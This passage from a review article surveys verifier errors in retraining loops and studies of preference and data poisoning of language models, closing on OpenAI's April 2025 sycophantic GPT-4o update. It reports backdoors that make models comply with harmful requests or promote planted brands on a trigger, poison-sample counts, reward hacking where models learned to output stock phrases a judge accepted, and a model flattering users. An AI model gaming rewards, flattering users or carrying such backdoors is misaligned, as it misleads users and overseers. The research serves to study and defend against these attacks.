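| Blind spot, random rejections | 81.8% | 80.2% | 74.7% | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Blind spot, consistent rejections | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

When the verifier's errors are random, an incorrect answer that passes once will probably fail a later check. With the blind spot, flawed answers pass every time, while the verifier rejects a tenth of the remaining correct ones each round. Consistently rejecting the unusual notation stops this decline in correct answers, but only because the notation disappears in the first round and the verifier then accepts everything left.

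Random errors can also become repeated ones once a reward model has learned them, as may have happened in Wei and Zhang's image loop that declined after random label flips. Adding verifiers does not help much if they all miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that nine leading language models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

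### How good a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition for filtering to work. They consider questions with two possible answers. A generator gives the wrong answer with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and incorrect ones at rate f. A new model then trains only on the accepted examples. With unlimited data, it succeeds if p is below the breakdown point

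$$p_* = \frac{1}{1+f/t}$$

This means that the accepted answers must include more correct than incorrect ones, since (1−p)t > pf rearranges to p < p_*. The new model is always right below the breakdown point, because correct examples outnumber incorrect ones, but above it the model learns the opposite of the truth and is always wrong. Without filtering, the breakdown point is 50%. The verifier in the worked example raises it to 75%, and a perfect verifier raises it to 100%.

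The jump is less sharp with limited data. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that a weak verifier worked best with about 10,000 selected examples, and that adding more made the new model worse. A plausible reason is that a larger sample averages out random errors but not the verifier's consistent ones.

They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. After training on 200,000 examples, it got about 20% of new problems right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19% of the time.

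New transformers trained on this model's answers were less accurate than the model itself, even with 10 million unfiltered examples. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, the new transformers were nearly twice as accurate as the original. Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a random share of the incorrect ones. With 10 million examples, the new model began to outperform the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting roughly 54% of incorrect answers.

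The paper describes the breakdown point of 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but its own accuracy figures put that error rate at about 80%. At 0.65, only about a third of the accepted answers would have been correct, and the new model still improved. The two-answer theory may be too strict here, because eigenvalue problems have countless possible wrong answers, so mistakes are scattered instead of concentrated on one answer that could outnumber the correct one.

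An experiment with news articles showed that a model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at verifying them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a news dataset, had it summarise every article, and tried three ways of selecting summaries to train the next model. Comparing them with human-written summaries worked best. A model trained on the eighth of the summaries selected this way beat one trained on all the human summaries. Selecting by Llama-2's own confidence also produced a model better than the original. But selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked little better than random selection.

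Feng and colleagues attribute this to the relation between the two models' errors. The breakdown point depends on how well a verifier separates this generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and Llama-3's confidence predicted Llama-2's mistakes poorly. The generator had also seen only an eighth of the articles, which helps explain why self-selection worked. Its successor could learn from the rest, even without new human-written summaries.

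### Early gains and a mistaken destination

Feng and colleagues filtered and retrained only once. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study many rounds. They also object that Feng and colleagues' theory treats synthetic data as real inputs with noisy labels, and so ignores how a generator's errors depend on the input.

Their theory uses linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs x. The true weights are θ*, and the first model estimates them from a limited set of real data. The verifier has a rough idea of the weights, represented by a range of radius r around a centre θ_c. It accepts an example if

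$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

Rejecting examples that lie far from the verifier's predictions pulls each new model towards θ_c. This removes some of the random error caused by the first model's small dataset, but adds the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling error. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error vanishes too and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

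A simplified example shows how early success can mislead. Suppose there is one weight to estimate, the first estimate is right on average with a variance of 0.8, and the verifier's centre is off by 1. If each round halves the distance to that centre and sampling error is negligible, the expected squared error after k rounds is

$$\frac{0.8}{4^k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{2^k}\right)^2$$

The error starts at 0.80, falls to 0.45 after one round, and then rises to 0.61, 0.78 and eventually 1. Stopping after one round would therefore nearly halve the error, but continuing would eventually make the model worse than the original. If the first estimate had a variance of 3, retraining with the same verifier would eventually produce a better model than the original. With an unbiased verifier, the second term disappears and the error falls to zero.

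In this theory, Yi and colleagues assume that the true parameter θ* lies within the verifier's range, so the verifier never rules it out. The model still drifts away from θ* if the range is not centred on it.

In their regression simulation, as predicted, a model retrained for 60 rounds with a biased verifier settled on the verifier's centre instead of the true weights. They also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With the best verifier, the Fréchet inception distance fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But that verifier had been trained on all 60,000, so it passed on information from real images that the generator never saw. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality levelled off early or got worse.

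In a third experiment, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. Its scores rose and then levelled off with filtering, and they fluctuated around the starting level without it. This supports the claim about early gains but doesn't test the claim about bias, because the filter chose summaries by the same measure as the final scores, which was how many words they shared with human summaries. A mistaken verifier therefore can't explain why the gains stopped.

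In *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance in maths training improved and later declined when each round used the same amount of reward-filtered data. Using more data in each successive round usually prevented the decline, though some runs still declined after very long training. The benefit of more data is consistent with the sampling-error term in Yi and colleagues' bound, but a biased reward could also have contributed to the decline.

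### Automatic rewards with measured errors

Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model grades them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This works like a retraining loop with hundreds of small rounds, so a repeated error can compound.

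If a verifier's errors are random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for an incorrect one by

$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

For the verifier in the worked example, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the training signal is 60% as strong as with a perfect verifier, before any rescaling by the algorithm. The strength of this signal depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, whereas filtering depends on their ratio. The verifier that accepts 3% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones filters as cleanly as this one, but its J is only 0.02.

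Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for real verifiers. The two for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The values of J follow from the other two columns.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
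| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B, a maths reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak language-model judge on medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Language models used as verifiers more often accept bad answers, though one learned verifier, AceMath-7B, errs by rejecting correct ones.

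These rates can also change as the generator improves. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, a verifier without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of incorrect answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the strong one's mistakes looked more convincing. If the verifier in the worked example rejected just 17% of incorrect answers, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 60% to only 62%. This comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence on how verifiers' error rates change during it.

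### Why papers disagree about tolerable noise

Two papers have titles that seem to contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted the rewards while training models to write code. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key for maths problems. The table compares their results with experiments by Lv and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise.

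| Experiment | Task and model | Error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lv and colleagues | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% correct, against 75.9% without noise |
| Lv and colleagues | Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Training collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues | Code, Qwen3 8B | Rewards reversed for 30% of groups of answers | About 2 points below clean training |
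| Plesner and colleagues | Code, Qwen3 8B | Rewards reversed for 10% of individual answers | Peak 3.6 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Code, Qwen3 8B | Mistakes of a small language-model judge | Peak 19.6 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Maths | Model's own mistakes as the answer key for 10% of questions | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Maths | Model's own mistakes as the answer key for every question | 9.8 points lower |
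| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Incorrect answers accepted if they contain "python" | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% without the error |

The type of error explains most of the disagreement. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for a whole group, training pushed the model in exactly the wrong direction for that group. They redrew which groups to reverse each time a question came up, so over many rounds the correct pushes outnumbered the wrong ones. With a share p of groups reversed, the average push is 1−2p times the clean one, or 40% of it at p = 0.3. Performance dropped sharply once they reversed 40% or more of the groups.

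Reversing individual answers did more damage, even at a lower rate, probably because it creates differences between answers that were tied. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves them tied and the model learns nothing from it, but reversing only one makes a correct answer look far worse than the rest. Groups with all correct answers become common as the model improves.

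The small judge was worse still. As training went on, its scores for the model's programs rose while the programs passed fewer of the real tests. A larger judge from the same family lowered peak performance by only 2.9 points. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but the programs the small judge accepted were less often correct. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge, so they can't say which of the small judge's errors caused the decline.

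*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that with random errors, a model improves at a speed proportional to J when J is positive and gets worse when J is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's coding experiments matched this prediction, but false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

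False acceptances are most dangerous when the model can easily produce whatever triggers them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, adding "python" to an answer earned a reward every time, so training made such answers more common until almost none were correct. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread. Training also failed, again without any attack, when a real language-model judge accepted stock opening phrases in place of an answer. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

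Consistent errors don't always grow. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which incomplete tests passed some faulty programs. These false passes raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other tests hardly changed, and the faulty programs didn't become more common over 800 steps.

Zhu and Kang's answer key did consistent damage because the model already tended to give those wrong answers and was often rewarded for them. A wrong key that the model never matches would mostly withhold rewards. They also found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers collected for such a key were correct, so a stated noise rate can be too high unless someone rechecks the labels.

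The effect of noisy rewards also depends on the model. Reversing 30% of rewards gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning, yet Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so their estimates of tolerable noise may be too optimistic for other models.

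Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than in its title. They tested on only 90 problems, and with 20% of groups reversed, their confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The loss also depends on training length, because random errors mainly slow learning, and a developer with a fixed budget may stop before the model catches up. In one set of experiments with fixed training lengths and a penalty for departing from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

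### Verified answers to narrow questions

A strong labeller can fix most wrong answers, but it does not affect which questions a model trains on. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five small language models write their own training questions, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and corrected the answers. Each round added 500 verified examples to the original human data, and the researchers retrained the starting model on everything collected so far.

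The table shows average scores on four reasoning tests after five rounds. Self-Instruct is a standard method in which a model writes new tasks based on a few examples. KITE is Luo and colleagues' method.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
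| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Self-Instruct added 2,500 verified examples to the human data, and all five models scored worse than with the human data alone, so verifying the answers wasn't enough to make the new examples useful. The models still beat their starting scores. The labeller and keeping the human data may both have helped prevent an outright decline.

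Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by estimating which skills each model had mastered. On school maths problems, synthetic training made Llama-3-8B better at money and data questions, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. Models tend to write the kinds of questions they handle well, so their practice sets contain few of the other kinds. The skill estimates are rough because a language model assigned the skills to each problem and no expert checked its assignments.

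KITE prompts for questions on the model's weak skills and keeps those on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately. Without the focus on weak skills, Llama-3-8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. In a longer run with the full method, Llama-3.2-3B improved on every test over nine rounds, with shrinking gains.

Every synthetic method used the same labeller, gpt-5-mini, so better labels can't explain KITE's lead over Self-Instruct. They could explain part of its lead over human data alone, because the models also learned from gpt-5-mini's answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often gpt-5-mini was wrong, so their results can't show how much labelling error the method would tolerate.

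## Experiments that poison the preferences used to train language models

Unlike an honest verifier that makes mistakes, an attacker can choose which judgements to corrupt. With language models, the usual method is preference poisoning, which means altering some of the recorded choices in a preference dataset, or adding false ones, to change the model trained on it. Wei and Zhang's label flips were an attack of this kind on an image generator retrained on its own output.

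In most experiments on language models, researchers start from a fixed dataset in which each entry has a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. They swap some labels or add their own pairs, train a model once, and compare it with a model trained on the clean data. Some train a reward model and then use it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

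These experiments use a fixed dataset, so the answers stay the same whatever the model has learned. In a retraining loop, the altered model writes the next round's options. If it has started to praise one brand, the next selectors see more praise of that brand, and honest selectors get more chances to reject it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the first round of poisoning and leave open whether later rounds would add to it or undo it.

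### One answer and three labels in a thousand

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make a reward model rank one chosen answer above or below the others. They built the reward model on Meta's LLaMA-7B and trained it on a dataset of about 30,000 answer pairs, each labeled for which answer was less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 if they trained on every pair, was enough for 100% success in both directions.

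They promoted the answer that the clean reward model had ranked lowest, which made it a difficult target. Accuracy on the test comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably have missed the poisoning.

The 0.3% figure is the most extreme result in the paper. Wu and colleagues explain that this dataset has a limited set of prompts and answers, with many duplicates, so a few labels determine how the reward model scores any one answer. On product reviews, the best attack needed 5% of the labels for full success. In two of three simulated robot tasks, it succeeded only slightly more than half the time with 10%. The language-model result also comes from a single run, while the other experiments were each run five times.

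Wu and colleagues then used poisoned reward models to train a language model. With 1% of the labels flipped, the language model chose a randomly picked target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. With 5% flipped, it did so 99% of the time.

An older attack called RankPoison, which aimed to make answers longer when a question began with "How", carried over less completely. According to *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model for 70% of such questions and 54% of the others, where about 50% would mean no difference. *RLHFPoison* (2023), a version of the same study, suggests that the attack was weaker because the poison reached the language model only through the reward model.

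### Twenty-two models and a trigger

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 language models on the same attacks. All the attacks were backdoors, which are meant to make a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In most tests, the trigger was a short, ordinary sentence.

One group of attacks made the preferred answer mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration in 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic. The other group reversed the labels on 5% of a second dataset to damage one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues trained each model with DPO and measured the change when the trigger was present. The table gives results for six of the models. The second column is the average rise in how often the model mentioned the planted term, and the last two are falls in the score from a separate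 reward model.

| Model | Planted name, rise in points | Helpfulness, fall in points | Honesty, fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 | 49.4 | 7.0 |
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 31.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 48.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54.0 | 55.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9 | 50.2 | 8.0 |

Yi-1.5-9B almost never mentioned the planted names, yet it lost as much helpfulness as models that mentioned them constantly. A model that resists one attack may therefore be vulnerable to another. Model size did not reliably predict resistance either. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, mentions rose by an average of 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

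A low score can also mean that the attacker picked a poor trigger. For Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger increased the rise in mentions of Tesla from about 5 points to 97. Poisoned models also responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. When the poisoned pairs contained the years 2024 and 2025, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score also fell from about 63 to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027.

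Without the trigger, the rate at which most models mentioned the names changed by less than two points, so an ordinary evaluation would not detect the attack. Llama-2-13B was an exception, with an average change of about seven points.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r and fitted a formula for how often the planted name appears. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Trump, with natural logarithms, it is

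$$\ln f = 182.42\,r - 5.82$$

The formula predicts that 0.30% of answers mention Trump with no poison, 0.36% with 0.1% of the pairs poisoned, 1.8% with 1% and 71% with 3%. Almost all of the increase comes between 1% and 3%. This is evidence against the conclusion they draw from the formula, that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula can't hold much beyond 3%, because above about 3.2% it predicts that more than 100% of answers mention Trump.

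### Changing one topic or changing everything

Each of these attacks targets one answer, name or trigger. The evidence suggests that a general shift away from what users like is harder to achieve. The narrow attacks worked with between 0.3% and 5% of the labels, while researchers who corrupt preferences without a specific target use much larger shares. *TPO* (2026), for example, tests training methods with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Its researchers chose that range as a serious test, so it doesn't measure how much corruption a model can tolerate. Plesner and colleagues' coding models also tolerated random reversals in a far larger share of answer groups. None of these studies runs a narrow and a general attack on the same model and data, which would be a fairer comparison.

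This difference is to be expected, because an attack on one topic only has to change the majority among the comparisons on that topic. In a dataset of a million comparisons, 1,000 might set praise for some brand against a neutral answer, with users preferring the neutral answer in 800 of them. An attacker who flips 301 of those 800 labels, or 0.03% of the dataset, gives the praise a majority, and a reward model that fits the labels will then score it higher. Reversing users' preferences on every topic would take more than 300,000 flipped labels, if users agree equally strongly everywhere.

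Both attacks corrupt just over 30% of the comparisons relevant to their goal. The narrow attack corrupts a tiny share of the whole dataset only because the other 999,000 comparisons have nothing to do with the brand. A backdoor needs even fewer corrupted comparisons, since hardly any honest ones contain the trigger and could counteract it. A real reward model generalises between topics, so the actual numbers would differ.

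Choosing which labels to flip also matters when the aim is only a general shift. In Wei and Zhang's image loop, targeted flips did damage far more reliably than the same number of random flips. Research on noisy preferences usually assumes random errors, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), so it can understate the damage from an attacker who picks which comparisons to corrupt.

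### A fixed number or a fixed share

Larger datasets are safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset offers no protection and makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

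The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

How far this result generalizes depends on the kind of clean data used. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger and trained the model to refuse it. They increased only the number of harmless instructions, so half of the examples with harmful requests were always poisoned. In pretraining, the extra documents did not contain the trigger. In both cases, the clean data lowered the overall share of poisoned data but never paired the trigger with normal behavior.

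*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite for a different attack on Google's Gemma-3. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. The conflict suggests that no single rule covers every attack.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference data. Fu and colleagues did, but they varied the share of poisoned pairs within one dataset, so the number changed too and their results can't separate the two effects. The arithmetic of the brand example suggests that the number should matter most for a backdoor, because honest people don't produce comparisons that contradict it. An attack on something that users keep judging, such as adversarial curation of ordinary outputs, requires a share of the relevant judgements, so the number needed grows with the number of honest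 users. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many hired clickers could spoil a model's general quality.

### Three rounds with a poisoned selector

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, came closest to poisoning a loop. They tried to make a language model mention one of six subjects, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively, without a trigger. They added pairs that favoured such mentions to two preference datasets and the desired answers to the fine-tuning examples. The added pairs amounted to 1% of the original size of one preference dataset and 4.6% of the other.

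The reward model, based on Google's FLAN-T5 XL, learned to favor the planted answers. In 88% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, it scored them above the answers people had originally preferred, against 22% for a clean reward model. On the other dataset, which came from Reddit, the figure was 90%, but the clean reward model already scored the planted answers higher 65% of the time. This may be because another language model had written them and they read better than Reddit comments. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% in both cases.

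Baumgärtner and colleagues then ran three rounds of selection. In each round, an 11-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the poisoned reward model picked the best one, and the next version of the language model trained on the picks. They counted a combination of dataset, name and sentiment as successful if the intended mentions increased over the rounds and appeared for at least 10% of prompts, and 18 of the 24 combinations were successful. Positive mentions reached at least 95% of prompts in 10 of 12 combinations. Negative mentions were harder to plant and stayed at 3% or less in five combinations.

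These percentages cover only the answer to each prompt that the poisoned reward model ranked highest. A user who received a single answer could see the name far less often. If a model includes the name in only a tenth of its answers, and the reward model always prefers those answers, the best of 32 will include it for 97% of prompts. In some cases, though, most of the model's answers did come to include the name. A clean reward model also began to pick such answers, which it did only once they were a majority.

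Choosing one answer from 32 can make the wanted mention spread quickly. If the reward model always picked an answer with the mention when there was one, the share of answers containing it would grow from 1% to about 28% after one round and to nearly 100% after two.

Attacks succeeded whenever the language model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round of selection. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning only the reward model would probably fail for names that a clean model rarely uses. Selection can make an output more common but can't create it, as in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. This limits what hostile selectors can do to a language model unless they, or someone else, can also plant text in its training data.

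The same poisoned reward model made every selection, and nobody collected new preferences between these rounds. This corresponds to φ = 1 in Wei and Zhang's formula. The experiment shows that the effect of poisoning can grow quickly when nobody corrects the reward model. A developer who kept asking honest users about the model's new answers might get a different result, because those users would see the brand in many answers and could rate those answers lower.

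### When clean training follows

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so a model poisoned in one stage may be trained on clean data in the next. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning, which made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. After clean preference training, it almost never worked, whether that training used DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning.

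The result changed when the preferences were poisoned too. In Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the four models, flipping 2% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed fully with DPO alone. Flipping 1% worked nearly as well when 0.5% of the refusal examples were also poisoned. Flipping 5% of a reward model's training pairs had almost no effect alone, but it brought out the backdoor in models whose fine-tuning data were also poisoned. This fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' finding that a poisoned reward model can only favor outputs the language model already produces.

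Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage runs are weak evidence for this because the later stage was either clean or poisoned from the start. The runs show that two attacks can reinforce each other, but showing that a backdoor survives clean training and can return would require a poisoned stage after a clean one.

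Other backdoors did survive clean training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on clean mathematical reasoning reduced an attack's success rate on a small Qwen model, but the rate stayed above 50%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a baseline backdoor whose success rate fell from 100% to between 40% and 49% after clean fine-tuning, then held or rose slightly during clean reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though a second way of writing the poison left a much weaker backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean pretraining weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

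A possible explanation is that the clean data differ in how directly they oppose the poison. Sanderson and colleagues took their clean preferences from a dataset about avoiding harm, so training on them rewarded the refusals that the backdoor was meant to switch off. Clean data on unrelated tasks would do less to make a model unlearn its response to a trigger that no longer appears in training. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

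### What the next model inherits

In a self-consuming loop, poison must also pass through the model's own outputs. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models, had them answer ordinary prompts, and searched the answers for the planted content. The attacks worked well on the poisoned models, but less than 0.1% of the answers contained the planted content.

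This happens because few prompts concern the attacker's topic. A model trained to praise one politician does so when someone asks about that politician. In four comparisons of attack topics with large sets of prompts, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the prompts were related to the topic. Liang and colleagues argue that poisoning even 40% of the first model's data would not help the attacker, who doesn't control which prompts produce the next training set. That protection is weaker for a product that trains on its users' conversations, since an attacker can use the product and write prompts about the topic.

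Poison that appears without a trigger can spread to a second model trained on the first model's output. Liang and colleagues designed an attack to make planted text appear in answers to unrelated prompts, and it affected the second model about as strongly as the first. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) reports that an image generator trained on a poisoned model's pictures also produced the planted logo. The poison in Baumgärtner and colleagues' strongest cases would probably spread in the same way, because the name appeared even in answers to unrelated prompts. Such answers would also be much easier to notice than a backdoor.

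### Models that judge their own answers

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that poisons a language model's preference data and then repeats the whole cycle, with new answers from the altered model and new judgements of those answers. It is therefore an open question whether the effect of the poisoning grows, persists or fades as the cycle repeats.

The question is especially relevant to self-rewarding language models. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes how such a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains by DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The new model then repeats the process. Poison in the first model could therefore affect both the answers and the scores.

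*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. By a rough calculation, this reward would make poison grow on prompts where the poisoned answer is already the most common one and fade on the others. In the large-K update, a round of selection multiplies an answer's probability by e^r, which here equals the probability itself. With two possible answers, each round therefore squares the odds between them. A poisoned answer that starts at 60% reaches 96% after three rounds, and one that starts at 40% falls to 4%. This is a prediction to test, because DPO does not follow the selection formula exactly and a model that scores answers in words may score them differently.

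Researchers are more concerned about accidental errors in such loops. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains reward models on their own predicted labels. It warns that wrong labels can spread and make the model worse over successive rounds, so it filters the labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does consider an attacker who adapts while a reward model is learning, and it uses real ratings of how helpful answers are. But its reward model is a weighted sum of text features, and no language model writes new answers in response.

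## What is known from deployed systems

In most laboratory attacks on preference data, the attacker edits the dataset directly, but a customer of a commercial product can only write prompts and rate the answers. Customers can't see how the company uses the ratings, and outsiders can't rerun its training, so much of the evidence on deployed systems comes from the companies themselves.

### What companies say about ratings

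According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for the commercial versions of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic doesn't train on those customers' chats by default, but it may do so when a customer sends feedback through the thumbs up or down button.

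In both cases the click can add a conversation to the training data, so it is a form of curation. But the companies have stated only what they allow themselves to do, not how often they do it.

The evidence for ChatGPT is firmer. In its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirms that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave. JourneyDB provides no such evidence about Midjourney.

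OpenAI discloses little about how it checks the ratings. The only cleaning step it describes on its data page is reducing the amount of personal information. It may well have other, undisclosed filters, since publishing its rules for spotting fake ratings would help attackers get around them.

ChatGPT's training also feeds model output back into later models less directly than the theoretical loops do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each round of post-training starts from a pretrained base model. OpenAI first trains that model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Earlier models can therefore influence later ones through the responses they write and the ratings their answers receive, but a new version needn't reproduce the last one's selected output.

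### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

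The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.7 to 0.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. Under the preference training formula with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of a flattering answer to about a third of their starting value, and the second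 multiplies them by about seven. OpenAI gives no weights in either statement, so these numbers are invented.

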